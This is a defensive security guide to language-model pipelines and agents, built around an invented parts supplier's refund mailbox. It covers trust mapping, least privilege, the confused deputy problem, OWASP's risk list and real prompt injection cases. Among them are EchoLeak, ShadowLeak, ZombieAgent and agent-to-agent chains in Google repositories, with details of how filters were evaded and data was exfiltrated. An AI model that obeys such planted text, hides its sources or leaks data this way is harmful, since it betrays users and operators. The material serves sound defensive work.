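# Securing automated language pipelines: how AI systems that read text and act on it fail, and how to limit the damage

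## What an automated language pipeline is

An automated language pipeline is software in which a language model reads text and its output triggers or feeds a further step that no person carries out. Examples include a mail system that sorts complaints into folders and a program that reads invoices and enters the amounts in the accounts. A clerk who pastes a letter into a chatbot and then decides what to do about the answer is not running a pipeline. Most of the other parts are ordinary: a trigger (such as a new email), code that passes data along, a database, and an outgoing mail server.

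### Text in, text out

A language model is a program that continues text. It breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete or reaches a length limit. The choice is usually partly random, so the same input can give different answers on different runs.

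The prompt is the model's input. In a pipeline, code assembles it from the operator's instructions, the incoming message and perhaps a database record. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which makes prompt injection possible. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so if the third email in a thread only makes sense given the first, the code has to include the first in the prompt again.

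Free-form prose is hard for other software to use, so developers usually ask for structured output, which is an answer in a fixed format. The format is often JSON, a plain-text notation made of named fields and their values. The values can be false even when software forces the answer into the right format.

A tool call is structured model output that names a function, such as one that queries a database or sends mail, and gives the values to run it with. The model itself doesn't run anything. Ordinary code in the surrounding software determines whether to run the function and normally adds the result to the prompt for the next round. Retrieval supplies knowledge that the model lacks. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and pastes them into the prompt.

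With these few parts people automate a fairly short list of jobs.

| Job | An everyday case | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Tag a message as order, complaint or junk | One label |
| Extract | Find the amount and due date in an invoice | A few fields |
| Summarise | Shorten a long ticket history for the next clerk | A paragraph |
| Route | Send refund requests to one process and fault reports to another | A choice of next step |
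| Draft | Answer a question about delivery times | A letter |
| Score | Rate a job application against the advertisement | A number, perhaps with reasons |
| Write queries or code | Turn "who has ordered nothing since June?" into a database query | Something a computer will run |

It is hard to know how common each is, since companies rarely publish their pipelines. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect applications in a visual editor, in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*. The model's main task was writing text in 31% of the templates, extraction in 18%, planning and carrying out several steps in 17%, and classification in just under 10%. Many shared templates are demonstrations, so these shares reflect what people try better than what companies run.

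### From rules to general models

Automated mail sorting is much older than language models. Early tools used hand-written rules, such as moving a message to a folder if its subject contained a certain phrase. In 1998, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues argued in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* that such rules require skilled users, need constant repair as junk mail changes, and give no degree of confidence. Their filter instead learned from mail that had already been sorted. It recorded which of 500 features each message contained (single words, phrases such as "FREE!", the type of the sender's address) and estimated the probability that a message with those features was junk. Because losing a real letter is worse than reading an advertisement, the filter discarded a message only if that probability was above 99.9%. On a small test set of 251 messages, 97.1% of those it flagged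 were junk when it used words alone, and all of them were when it also used the hand-chosen phrases and other features.

The same technique then spread from filtering spam to sorting mail into folders, forwarding it within a company and answering it automatically, according to *Development of email classifier in Brazilian Portuguese using feature selection* (2019). Customer mail was harder to classify than spam. *Message Classification in the Call Center*, by Busemann, Schmeier and Arens, describes a system from around 2000 for the call centre that supported AOL's German software. It sorted e-mails into 47 categories, each tied to a standard reply. The best learning method they tried picked the right category 56% of the time and had it among its top five suggestions 78% of the time. This was accurate enough to be useful because a call-centre agent checked the suggestion, edited the text and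 sent the reply.

To train a classifier of this kind, someone has to collect and label examples for every category, and do it again when a new product brings new questions. But whatever a customer writes, the classifier can only output one of 47 labels.

General language models removed both limits. Adding a category now takes one more sentence in the prompt, and the component that sorts the mail can also extract the order number, translate the complaint and write the answer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 14 of the 20 teams interviewed used off-the-shelf models without further training. But this single component also accepts any input and can produce any output, including a promise to a customer that nobody at the company approved.

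Tang and colleagues saw the practical advantage of a general language model when they labelled their templates by task. On a sample of 200 hand-labelled templates, keyword rules matched the hand labels 40.5% of the time, a ready-made classifier with no training on the task 14.5%, and a general language model 96%. The keyword rules wrongly put templates under "extraction" because words like "extract" and "parse" appear throughout the templates. I would not read too much into the gap, partly because the comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same categories.

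### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents in the way most developers now do. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of steps, while in an agent, the model chooses the next step. An agent runs in a simple loop. The prompt lists the available tools, the model produces a tool call, and code runs the call and adds the result to the prompt. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

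Workflows are predictable. Developers can test each step alone, and each model call has a smaller, easier task. Agents suit work where the number of steps can't be known beforehand, such as tracking down a fault in a large program. They can also recover when a step fails, a strength that is central to Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a separate guide. But agents need more model calls, and their errors build on one another. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the whole chain has about an 82% chance. Anthropic's advice to start with the simplest design that works carries some weight, because the company sells model calls and simpler designs use fewer of them.

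Practice in 2025 showed the same preference. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran structured workflows, mainly to keep control and let experts check the work. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed test environment. The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions, though. One insurance system always goes through coverage, medical necessity and risk in that order, but the model decides how to carry out each step. The sample is small and weighted towards the researchers' own contacts. It also dates from April to November 2025, so the proportions may well have changed since.

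Adoption is growing mostly at large organisations. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures rely on respondents' own accounts of their employers. They are also a poor count of simple fixed pipelines, because the survey defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow".

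### One message through the mailbox

An invented supplier of machine parts receives 10,000 messages a month in its support mailbox. A language model classifies each message, extracts the order number, judges whether a refund is due and drafts the reply. Ordinary code looks up the order and pays refunds of up to €50, while larger refunds go to a person. In this naive first version, the code also sends the reply as drafted. This pipeline is a workflow because its steps always run in the same order.

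An honest message arrives on 15 September:

```
Subject: Damaged gasket set

Hello, the gasket set from order 48213 arrived yesterday with a
tear in the largest ring. The same set from my March order, 41877,
was fine. Could I have my money back?
Anna Brandt
```

The code puts the message into a prompt:

```
You sort mail for a parts supplier. Read the message below.
Give its category (delivery, refund, technical, other) and the
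number of the order it is about.
```

[Anna Brandt's message, in full]
```

The model returns two fields:

```
{"category": "refund", "order_number": "48213"}
```

Because the category is "refund", the code looks up the order and builds another prompt:

```
Decide whether a refund is due under the rule below, and draft
a reply to the customer.

Rule: full refund for parts reported damaged within 30 days
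of delivery.
Date of message: 15 September
Order 48213: gasket set, €38.90, delivered 14 September

[Anna Brandt's message, in full]
```

The model answers:

```
{"refund_due": true,
 "reply": "Dear Ms Brandt, we are sorry that the gasket set
 arrived damaged. We are refunding the full price of €38.90."}
```

The code takes the price from the order record, checks that it is below €50, pays the refund and sends the letter. Nobody at the supplier has read anything or seen the gasket. That may be reasonable for €38.90, and a busy clerk would probably have taken Ms Brandt's word too.

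Tang and colleagues describe a real design close to the mailbox example, an n8n template that checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, sorts new messages into categories such as "Inquiry" and "Finance/Billing", and writes a reply with a prompt made for that category. Unlike the mailbox example, it saves the reply as a draft instead of sending it. Of the templates they collected, 68% had a path from the model's output to an external action, such as a message or a database entry, with no human approval that the researchers could detect. They found an approval step before such an action in 2.8%. These figures describe the templates as designed, and a company that adopts one may well add its own checks.

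### Manipulation and unaided error

Ms Brandt's message mentions two order numbers. Suppose the model returns 41877, the one from March. The code accepts it because the format is right and the order exists. The next prompt then contains a delivery date in March, well outside the 30 days, so Ms Brandt receives a polite reply refusing her money she is owed. This is a silent error, a wrong output that no later step rejects because it is well formed. Ordinary checks can miss such errors. The code in an invoice template that Tang and colleagues examined repairs malformed output, looks for duplicates, compares the result with existing records and passes ambiguous cases to a person, but these steps don't fully establish that the extracted amount matches the one on the invoice.

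Someone can also make the pipeline fail on purpose. A sender can lie about a torn gasket, but can now also write text intended to make the model return "refund_due" as true regardless of the refund rule. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it depart from the task its operator set. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model was given to process, such as a customer's email. Vendors treat this as a real risk. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, describes filters against such content in Google's no-code tool for automating office tasks, and a setting that makes a flow wait for its owner's approval before it emails anyone outside the organisation.

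The same weakness can matter very differently depending on whether an honest customer or an attacker triggers it. If the model misreads one honest message in a hundred, the supplier has about a hundred wrong outcomes a month, scattered over its customers, and can estimate the damage by checking a sample. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it the next day with another order number.

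## Mapping who can write to the pipeline, what it can reach and whose authority it uses

How much an attacker gains by fooling the model depends on what the pipeline does with the model's output. Securing the pipeline therefore starts with a map, made before anyone chooses a model or a filter. The map lists every source of text and who can write to it, every system the pipeline can read or change, every route by which data can leave, and the identity each step runs under, meaning the account or key it uses to log in to another system.

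The mailbox example is a common design. Google built a very similar support agent, which handles returns and can issue refunds, as the test case for its advice on securing agents. Suppose the supplier's developers took the usual shortcuts. The code reads orders through the web shop's database account because that account already existed. One key from the payment provider covers all refunds, which go back to the card that paid for the order.

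| Step | Text it takes in, and who can influence it | What it can read or change | Way out | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the message | Subject, body, attachments, reply address: anyone with an e-mail account | Reads the whole support mailbox | None | Support mailbox account |
| Classify, extract the order number (model) | The full message: anyone | Nothing directly | Text goes to the model's provider | The supplier's model key |
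| Look up the order (code) | The order number from the model: anyone | Every order, to read or change | None | The web shop's database account |
| Judge the refund, draft the reply (model) | The message again: anyone. The refund rule: staff. The order record: staff, and customers in its free-text fields | Nothing directly | Text goes to the model's provider | The supplier's model key |
| Pay the refund (code) | The refund decision from the model: anyone. The price from the order record: staff | Can refund any payment in full | Money to the card that paid | Payment key |
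| Send the reply (code) | The draft from the model: anyone | Adds to the sent mail | E-mail to the reply address in the message | Support mailbox account |

"Anyone" appears in every row, even for steps that never read the message directly. The order lookup, for example, uses a number from the model, and the sender can influence that number. A safe rule is to treat the model's output as if the least trusted person whose text was in the prompt had written it.

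Untrusted text is any text that someone other than the pipeline's owner or an authorised user could have written or altered. It can also be stored in the supplier's own records. The first version of the pipeline puts only the item, price and delivery date in the prompt. If a developer later adds the delivery note from the supplier's database, the prompt will also contain words that a customer typed into the web shop months ago.

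A design document would probably not show two of these entries. The €50 limit exists only in the supplier's code, while the payment key allows refunds of any size, so a bug or a stolen key removes the limit. Replies go to the reply address in the message, which the sender chooses. Whoever draws the map has to read the code and the account settings to find these details.

Alger (2026), in *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss*, quotes Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, who recommends much the same exercise. He suggests identifying the least trusted party who can supply content to each automation, then assessing the workflow as if that party were hostile. He thinks this takes a week, while the engineering fixes take quarters.

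### Acting for someone without the right to ask

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output replaced the billing records.

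The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler's request didn't record that this write was on the user's behalf. The compiler was a confused deputy, which is a program with authority that acts for someone without it.

The order lookup in the mailbox example has the same problem. Suppose a stranger writes, "Did order 48213 arrive, and what was in it?" The code fetches Ms Brandt's record using the web shop's account, the model drafts an answer, and the stranger learns what she bought and when it came. Order numbers have five digits, so the stranger can guess others, such as 48214, and ask about those too.

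Noma Labs, the research arm of a security company, published this problem under the name "workflow identity hijacking" on 9 September 2026. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives the example of an attacker who writes to an organisation's public support address and asks for sensitive information from the finance director's latest e-mail. The workflow has access to the director's mailbox, so it sends the information back. Sasi Levi, who leads the research at Noma Labs, distinguishes this from prompt injection because it exploits the authority a workflow uses to carry out a valid request, rather than manipulating how the model follows instructions.

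The distinction affects the choice of defence. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would not catch the stranger's question, because it could match Ms Brandt's word for word.

Noma Labs reported one instance, in Google Workflows, and says Google confirmed a fix. Neither IT Brew nor Alger mentions a victim, and several of the executives Alger quotes work for companies that sell access controls. Smith says the flaw is the confused deputy problem under a new name, and he seems right. An owner can use the map to check for it without waiting for statistics.

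Levi's first remedy is to check the sender's domain and drop requests from outside the organisation. This suits an internal reporting tool, but all the supplier's customers are outside. A sender can also forge an address unless the mail server verifies it. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a more serious case of trusting an e-mail address in ServiceNow, a platform for running company IT services. TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't* explains that ServiceNow's chatbot interface accepted an e-mail address and a secret that was the same for every customer as proof of identity. An attacker who knew an administrator's address could trigger agents with the administrator's rights.

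Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* sorts such cases by which check was missing. ServiceNow's platform applied the impersonated user's permissions but never verified who was making the request. In a Microsoft case, the system checked the victim's right to read the data but not the address the output went to.

Of the two, the destination is easier for the supplier to check. If code sends replies only to the e-mail address in the order record, Ms Brandt receives the reply to the stranger's question and the stranger learns nothing. Customers who write from a second address would need a clerk's help. Restricting replies this way is a simple form of what Levi calls an "explicit authorization checkpoint" between the model's output and a sensitive action.

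### A public agent that could start a privileged one

Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, a software library for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. Outsiders propose changes as pull requests and report problems as issues, and maintainers decide which changes to merge. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how two agents in this repository, each fairly reasonable alone, together created an attack path. He works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

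One agent read and triaged incoming pull requests. It had three tools, which let it fetch a request's details, add a label and post a comment. A more powerful agent started when someone posted a comment beginning with its name, and took the rest of the comment as its prompt. A check allowed only privileged users to start it, but the triage agent posted through an ordinary user account with collaborator status, which was enough to pass the check.

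An attacker therefore only had to open a pull request whose description led the triage agent to post the right comment. Lisichkin's early attempts failed because the model followed the repository's contribution guidelines. He succeeded when he presented the comment as a step the guidelines required. The check then passed because a collaborator had posted the comment, and the second agent started with the attacker's words as its prompt.

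The second agent could run any command on its machine, including one that read the job's access token. The token couldn't add code to the repository, but it could edit other people's comments, submit reviews and dismiss review requests. That was enough to forge a record showing that a colleague had requested a review and the agent had approved the change. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer still had to merge the change, but it hardened the repository.

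Within days Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness, and compromising them could do more damage. The first automatically analysed issues from outsiders. Its collaborator account could post the command that started the second, which wrote code to fix the issue. The second agent's environment contained the account's long-lived token and a key to Google Cloud. Lisichkin showed on video how an attacker could use an issue to steal the token. He couldn't establish whether the token allowed changes to the main code, and Google said any code would go through a further internal review before reaching its codebase. The workflows were no longer in the repository by 2 July 2026.

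Pillar Security is somewhat generous in calling this the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation in production. Lisichkin tested the first chain in his own copy of the setup, and nobody reports an attacker completing it on the live repository. However, another researcher had already made the live triage agent post a harmless marker, so the chain's first link had worked on the live system.

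The check established who had posted the comment, but not what had influenced the poster. The mailbox example could have the same gap. Suppose the supplier lets staff release a larger refund by writing to the support mailbox from a company address. The pipeline also sends from a company address, so a customer could forge a staff approval by setting the support mailbox as the reply address and getting the model to draft the words of a release. The supplier therefore needs to trace each output on the map to see whether it can return as an input elsewhere and be trusted more than the input that led to it.

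### Two tests for dangerous combinations

In June 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, proposed a quick test for what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. When a system has all three, an attacker's text can make the model find private data and send it out. Getting private data out to someone not entitled to it is usually called exfiltration.

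Meta published a broader version that October, the "Agents Rule of Two". Unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state (alter records or move money, say) or communicate externally

The mailbox example fails both tests. Anyone can write to the mailbox, the prompt for the refund decision contains a customer's order record, and code sends the reply. Saving replies as drafts for a clerk, as the n8n template from Tang and colleagues does, would satisfy Willison's test, but the design would still fail Meta's because refunds would go out automatically. Meta's test is more useful here, since an attacker who wants money may not care about data.

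The simplest way to satisfy Meta's rule would be to have a clerk approve the refunds too, but the supplier would then lose much of the automation it wanted. A later section on structure compares arrangements that preserve more of it.

A pipeline can pass either test and still be unsafe, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can cause harm even without private data. For example, a pipeline that had no access to customer records but gave a €20 voucher to anyone who complained persuasively would satisfy the Rule of Two and still give money away.

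Counting properties one agent at a time also misses risks that arise when one agent can start another. The triage agent in Google's repository read untrusted text and posted comments, but its tools gave it no private data. The agent it could start had more power, but a reviewer who trusted the check on commenters might have concluded that only trusted people could instruct it. Both agents would then have passed when reviewed separately. Anyone who applies the Rule of Two has to count the properties along the whole path from an outsider's text to the last action, including steps that run in other sessions.

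The tests also don't cover whether the person asking is entitled to the information or how much of it the prompt contains. They give the same result whether Ms Brandt or a stranger asks about her order. Sending replies only to the recorded address keeps the stranger from receiving her details, but the count stays at three. The count also stays the same if a prompt contains the whole order database instead of one record. Both tests are designed to find opportunities for an attacker, so neither would flag an honest message from which the model extracts the wrong order number.

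### Cutting authority down to the job

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. Failing to apply it to a language model is a large part of what security specialists call excessive agency. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community that publishes free guidance on software security. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output to lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to go wrong.

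It names three root causes. Excessive functionality means the system has tools or functions the task doesn't need. Excessive permissions means those tools have too much access to the systems behind them, as when a tool meant to act for one user logs in with a shared, highly privileged account. Excessive autonomy means consequential actions (those that change records, spend money, disclose data or send something outside) go ahead without a separate check. The mailbox example has all three, and the identity column of the map is the place to start removing them.

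| Identity | What it allows now | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order database account | Read and change every field of every order | Read the item, price, delivery date and customer's e-mail address |
| Payment key | Refund any payment in full | Refund up to €50, once per order, within a daily total |
| Support mailbox account | Read all stored mail, write to any address | Read new messages, write to the address in the order record |

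The daily limit matters because a limit on each refund doesn't limit their total. A thousand successful false claims at €50 would cost €50,000. With a daily limit of €1,500, the pipeline would stop after 30 such refunds, and someone would presumably ask why. If the payment provider can't attach these limits to a key, the supplier can put the key in a small separate program that enforces them and give the pipeline access only to that program.

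Permissions are often wider than they look. Lisichkin dismissed the right to write to GitHub issues as weak, then learned from another researcher's article that it includes editing and deleting existing ones. Similarly, a list of permitted commands can also allow any program those commands can start. A check limited the code-writing agent's commands to two programs, but one of them, git, can start others, and no check covered the files the agent wrote.

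Least privilege doesn't remove the confused deputy problem. Any customer may write in, so over a month the pipeline needs access to every order, although each message justifies access to only one. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, also in Alger, proposes short-lived credentials tied to the person making the request. This works well where people log in, but someone who sends an e-mail hasn't logged in, so the supplier still needs a check for each message, such as the recorded reply address.

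### Using OWASP's 2026 list as a checklist

On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published its latest *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (LLM stands for large language model). SC Media gives the full ranking in an article produced in partnership with the project. The last column of the table below gives a question about the mailbox example for each entry.

| 2026 place | Risk | 2025 place | Question for the map |
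|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Which prompts contain text that an outsider could have written? |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Which order details can reach a reply, and who receives it? |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | What can each account do beyond its job? |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Who supplies the model, the code libraries and any templates? |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Who could alter the data behind the model's behaviour? |
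| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | How many model calls can one sender cause in a day? |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Which false statements would lead straight to a payment or letter? |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Would it matter if a customer read the whole prompt? |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | If the pipeline searches stored documents, can one customer's text affect another's answer? |
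| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Does any program run or display the model's output without checking it? |

The questions overlap. If a stranger obtains Ms Brandt's order details, that is both a disclosure and a sign that the pipeline has too much authority, and the fix is the same whichever row the problem goes under. Some rows hardly apply yet. The mailbox example makes two model calls per message, so a sender can run up costs only by sending a lot of mail. An agent's costs are harder to limit. In an account of the list by the software-security company ReversingLabs, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security notes that one request to an agent can turn into hundreds of operations, and recommends limits on steps, tool calls and spending.

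The ranking deserves some caution. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. According to ReversingLabs, for 2026 the project also assembled 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* gives the same two incident counts, while OWASP's announcement refers only to thousands of incidents. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override collective judgement, but thought a wide gap between the vote and the incident data should still be able to change an entry's rank.

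Excessive agency rose because both expert judgement and the incident record supported it. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says in OWASP's announcement that the two agree most clearly on this risk. A change in what people build may explain the rise. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early applications were chat windows or single-step tools, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file permissions had become the norm. Input that fools a chatbot into giving a bad answer can lead an agent to delete a file.

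*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that OWASP's advice includes minimising the tools a model can use, what those tools do and what permissions they have. Larry Maccherone of the company Lumenize disagrees with this emphasis. He argues in ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve in advance behaviour that an agent generates afresh on each run. He has a point about open-ended agents, but his argument has little force for the mailbox example, whose only effects on the outside world are paying a refund and sending a letter. A developer can write limits for both in an afternoon.

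Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few clean cases in the incident record, partly because three-quarters of the weight went to practitioners who regard it as the main threat. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, reads the low count as a sign that defences are working. That is hard to reconcile with list founder Steve Wilson's view, in the same article, that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. The count may also be low because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in published software. If a company's private refund pipeline follows a customer's hidden instruction, the incident will rarely produce an entry, and the company may never notice it.

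By contrast, Invicti reports that misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote, but the combined ranking moved it up only two places. Ordinary wrong answers may therefore deserve more attention from pipeline owners than seventh place suggests.

The stronger reason for keeping injection at the top is that the model still receives instructions and outside text as one sequence. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo argues in ReversingLabs that, because of this, each mitigation makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. The project's leaders therefore advise builders to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when they do.

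## How outside text takes control: prompt injection

Prompt injection works because the model receives its operator's instructions and an outsider's text as one sequence of tokens. The code that assembles the refund prompt holds the supplier's rule and Ms Brandt's message as separate pieces, but the model computes each new token from the combined text.

Developers also train models to follow instructions by showing them many requests paired with good answers. As a result, models tend to act on text that reads like a request, wherever it appears. Most chat models get special tokens that mark where the operator's text ends and other text begins, and training teaches them to give the operator's text more weight. But this is also a learned tendency that no software enforces, and it can fail on wording the training didn't cover.

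An injection only has to make the attacker's preferred answer a more likely continuation than the correct one, so it doesn't have to look like a command. For example, a customer's message to the supplier could include a paragraph laid out like an internal note, saying that a clerk has already checked the claim. The model has no reliable way to tell that the customer wrote the note.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

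Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after an older problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language many programs use to query databases. Suppose the supplier's code looks up an order by pasting whatever the customer typed into an SQL command. A customer who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the value early, and the database will run the rest as part of the command.

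Parameterised queries fixed this. The code sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the value separately:

```
command:  SELECT item, price FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?
value:    48213
```

The gap tells the database where a value belongs. Whatever the customer typed, the database compares it with order numbers and never runs it.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. A model only predicts the next token, whether the text before it is an instruction or data. Developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to prefer the operator's instructions, but the underlying system still doesn't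 separate the two.

Ordinary language is also harder to handle safely because the model has to interpret it. An order number can fill a gap in a database command because the database doesn't need to interpret the number. But Ms Brandt's message ends with a request, "Could I have my money back?", and the pipeline is useless unless the model understands the request and lets it affect the output. The supplier wants customers' requests to count as claims under the refund rule, but not as changes to the rule.

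*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models distinguish their instructions from the text they have to process. The test uses short extra tasks with easily recognised answers, placing each one once among the instructions and once in the text. A model with good separation does each extra task only when it appears among the instructions. None of the models tested separated the two well. Better prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

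David C prefers to compare the model to Hardy's confused deputy, a compiler that used its own authority for a user who had none. Programmers can repair a compiler, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". Its owner can make attacks rarer and less damaging but has to accept some remaining risk. If the owner can't accept that risk, the job may not suit a language model. This is a judgement about current models rather than a proof, and he says only that there is a good chance the problem will never have a complete fix. Google's security staff don't expect a complete fix soon either. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't the kind of problem one solves and moves on from.

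### Five stages of an attack

In the earliest injections, the attacker was the person using the application. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, credit Perez and Ribeiro with describing two aims of these attacks in 2022, which were to make the application do a different task and to make it reveal its hidden instructions. A year later, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could be someone other than the user. They hid instructions in a web page, and a chatbot followed them when it read the page for a user. This indirect form matters most for pipelines, where the input is often written only by an outsider.

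A successful indirect attack has up to five stages:

1. Entry: the attacker puts text somewhere the pipeline reads.
2. Retrieval: the pipeline's software copies that text into a prompt.
3. Takeover: the text changes what the model produces.
4. Action: the output causes a step with a real effect.
5. Way out: if the attacker wants data, something carries it to them.

In the mailbox example, entry and retrieval take no effort because the code puts every message into a prompt. The refund is the action, and the reply can carry data out. Attacks on other systems have needed more ingenuity at some stage.

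### EchoLeak: one e-mail to an office assistant

To answer an office worker's question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the worker's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Outsiders can't query it, but Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, found a way to steal data through it with a single e-mail. The group's head explains the attack in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open or click anything.

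The attacker needed the victim's address, and needed the victim to ask Copilot something that would bring up the e-mail. The second condition was harder to meet because a short e-mail would match few questions. Search systems of this kind often turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the passages whose numbers are closest to those for the question. Aim Labs sent a long e-mail, divided into sections with headings on everyday subjects such as leave or onboarding new staff, and repeated the instructions under each heading. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but it retrieved the e-mail for questions on various topics.

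Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. The e-mail got past it by addressing its instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. Business mail is full of instructions to its recipient, so a filter strict enough to catch this e-mail would probably also block a lot of legitimate mail.

The instructions made the model pick the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft had two safeguards. One removed outside links from answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The other limited which sites the page could load images from, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request. The e-mail also asked its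 reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it.

An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, meaning the chat so far and whatever the search had retrieved. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content.

They also call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, where "real-world" means that the product was real, not that a theft took place. However, Willison (2025), in a short post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs mainly removed the need for the victim to click and showed that several standard safeguards could fail in a row.

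### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: a way round the repair

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent searches sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how one e-mail could make the agent send personal data from the inbox to a stranger's server. The attack worked only if the victim had connected Gmail, had something worth stealing in it and asked the agent to research recent e-mails. Radware sells security products, including protection for agents.

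Radware's first attempts failed. One e-mail openly told the agent to send the data, and another claimed that the user had asked for this, but the agent refused both. The researchers then asked the agent which tools it had and studied the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. In their next version, they named the browsing tool, blamed failures on the network and asked for retries. The agent now opened the attacker's address some of the time, but often without the data. Finally, they told it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. Radware says this worked because the layer handling outgoing requests then received only what looked like a harmless string. The attack then succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran.

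Unlike EchoLeak, this attack would have been invisible to a company watching its own network, because the request came from OpenAI's servers and not from the user's browser.

OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as given, with nothing added, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Within two months of that fix, the Radware researcher Zvika Babo had found a way around it, described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*. His e-mail supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and the agent spelled out the stolen data by opening them one at a time. This complied with the restriction because the agent never altered an address, but each choice among the 36 addresses still conveyed about five bits of information.

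The repair blocked one route for leaking information, but outside text could still take control of the model. Any choice by the model that an outsider can observe will carry information, so an owner who blocks these routes one by one may have to keep doing so for a long time. A later section on output checks explains how to restrict links and images.

Babo extended the attack in two ways. A file that the victim shared with ChatGPT could write instructions into its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, so that the leak continued in later chats. An injected agent could also collect addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server could send the same e-mail to each address. OpenAI fixed these vulnerabilities in December 2025, but Radware doesn't describe how.

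### Gemini CLI: from a public issue to a cloud account

*A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) traces a path from a public issue to control of a Google Cloud project. The path starts in the public GitHub repository for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, where anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue. Lisichkin had found one agent that could start another in a different repository, but this path needed only one agent.

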